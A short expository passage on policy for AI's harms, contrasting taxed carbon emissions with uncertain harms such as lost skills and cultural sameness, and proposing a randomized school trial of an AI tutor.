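A company's private beliefs about harm matter little for pollution, because a meter records how much electricity a data centre uses and the company pays the same tax per tonne of carbon whatever its managers believe about the climate. Those beliefs matter more for the loss of skill, where the harm is uncertain and companies have reason to be optimistic. Before approving an AI tutor for all schools, a government could let some schools, chosen at random, use it for two years, then compare how their pupils and pupils at other schools do in exams taken without AI.

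A small trial would reveal much less about culture. If 1,000 writers out of ten million use the same chatbot, readers will hardly notice that their plots are alike. The loss of variety becomes serious only when a large share of writers use the chatbot.
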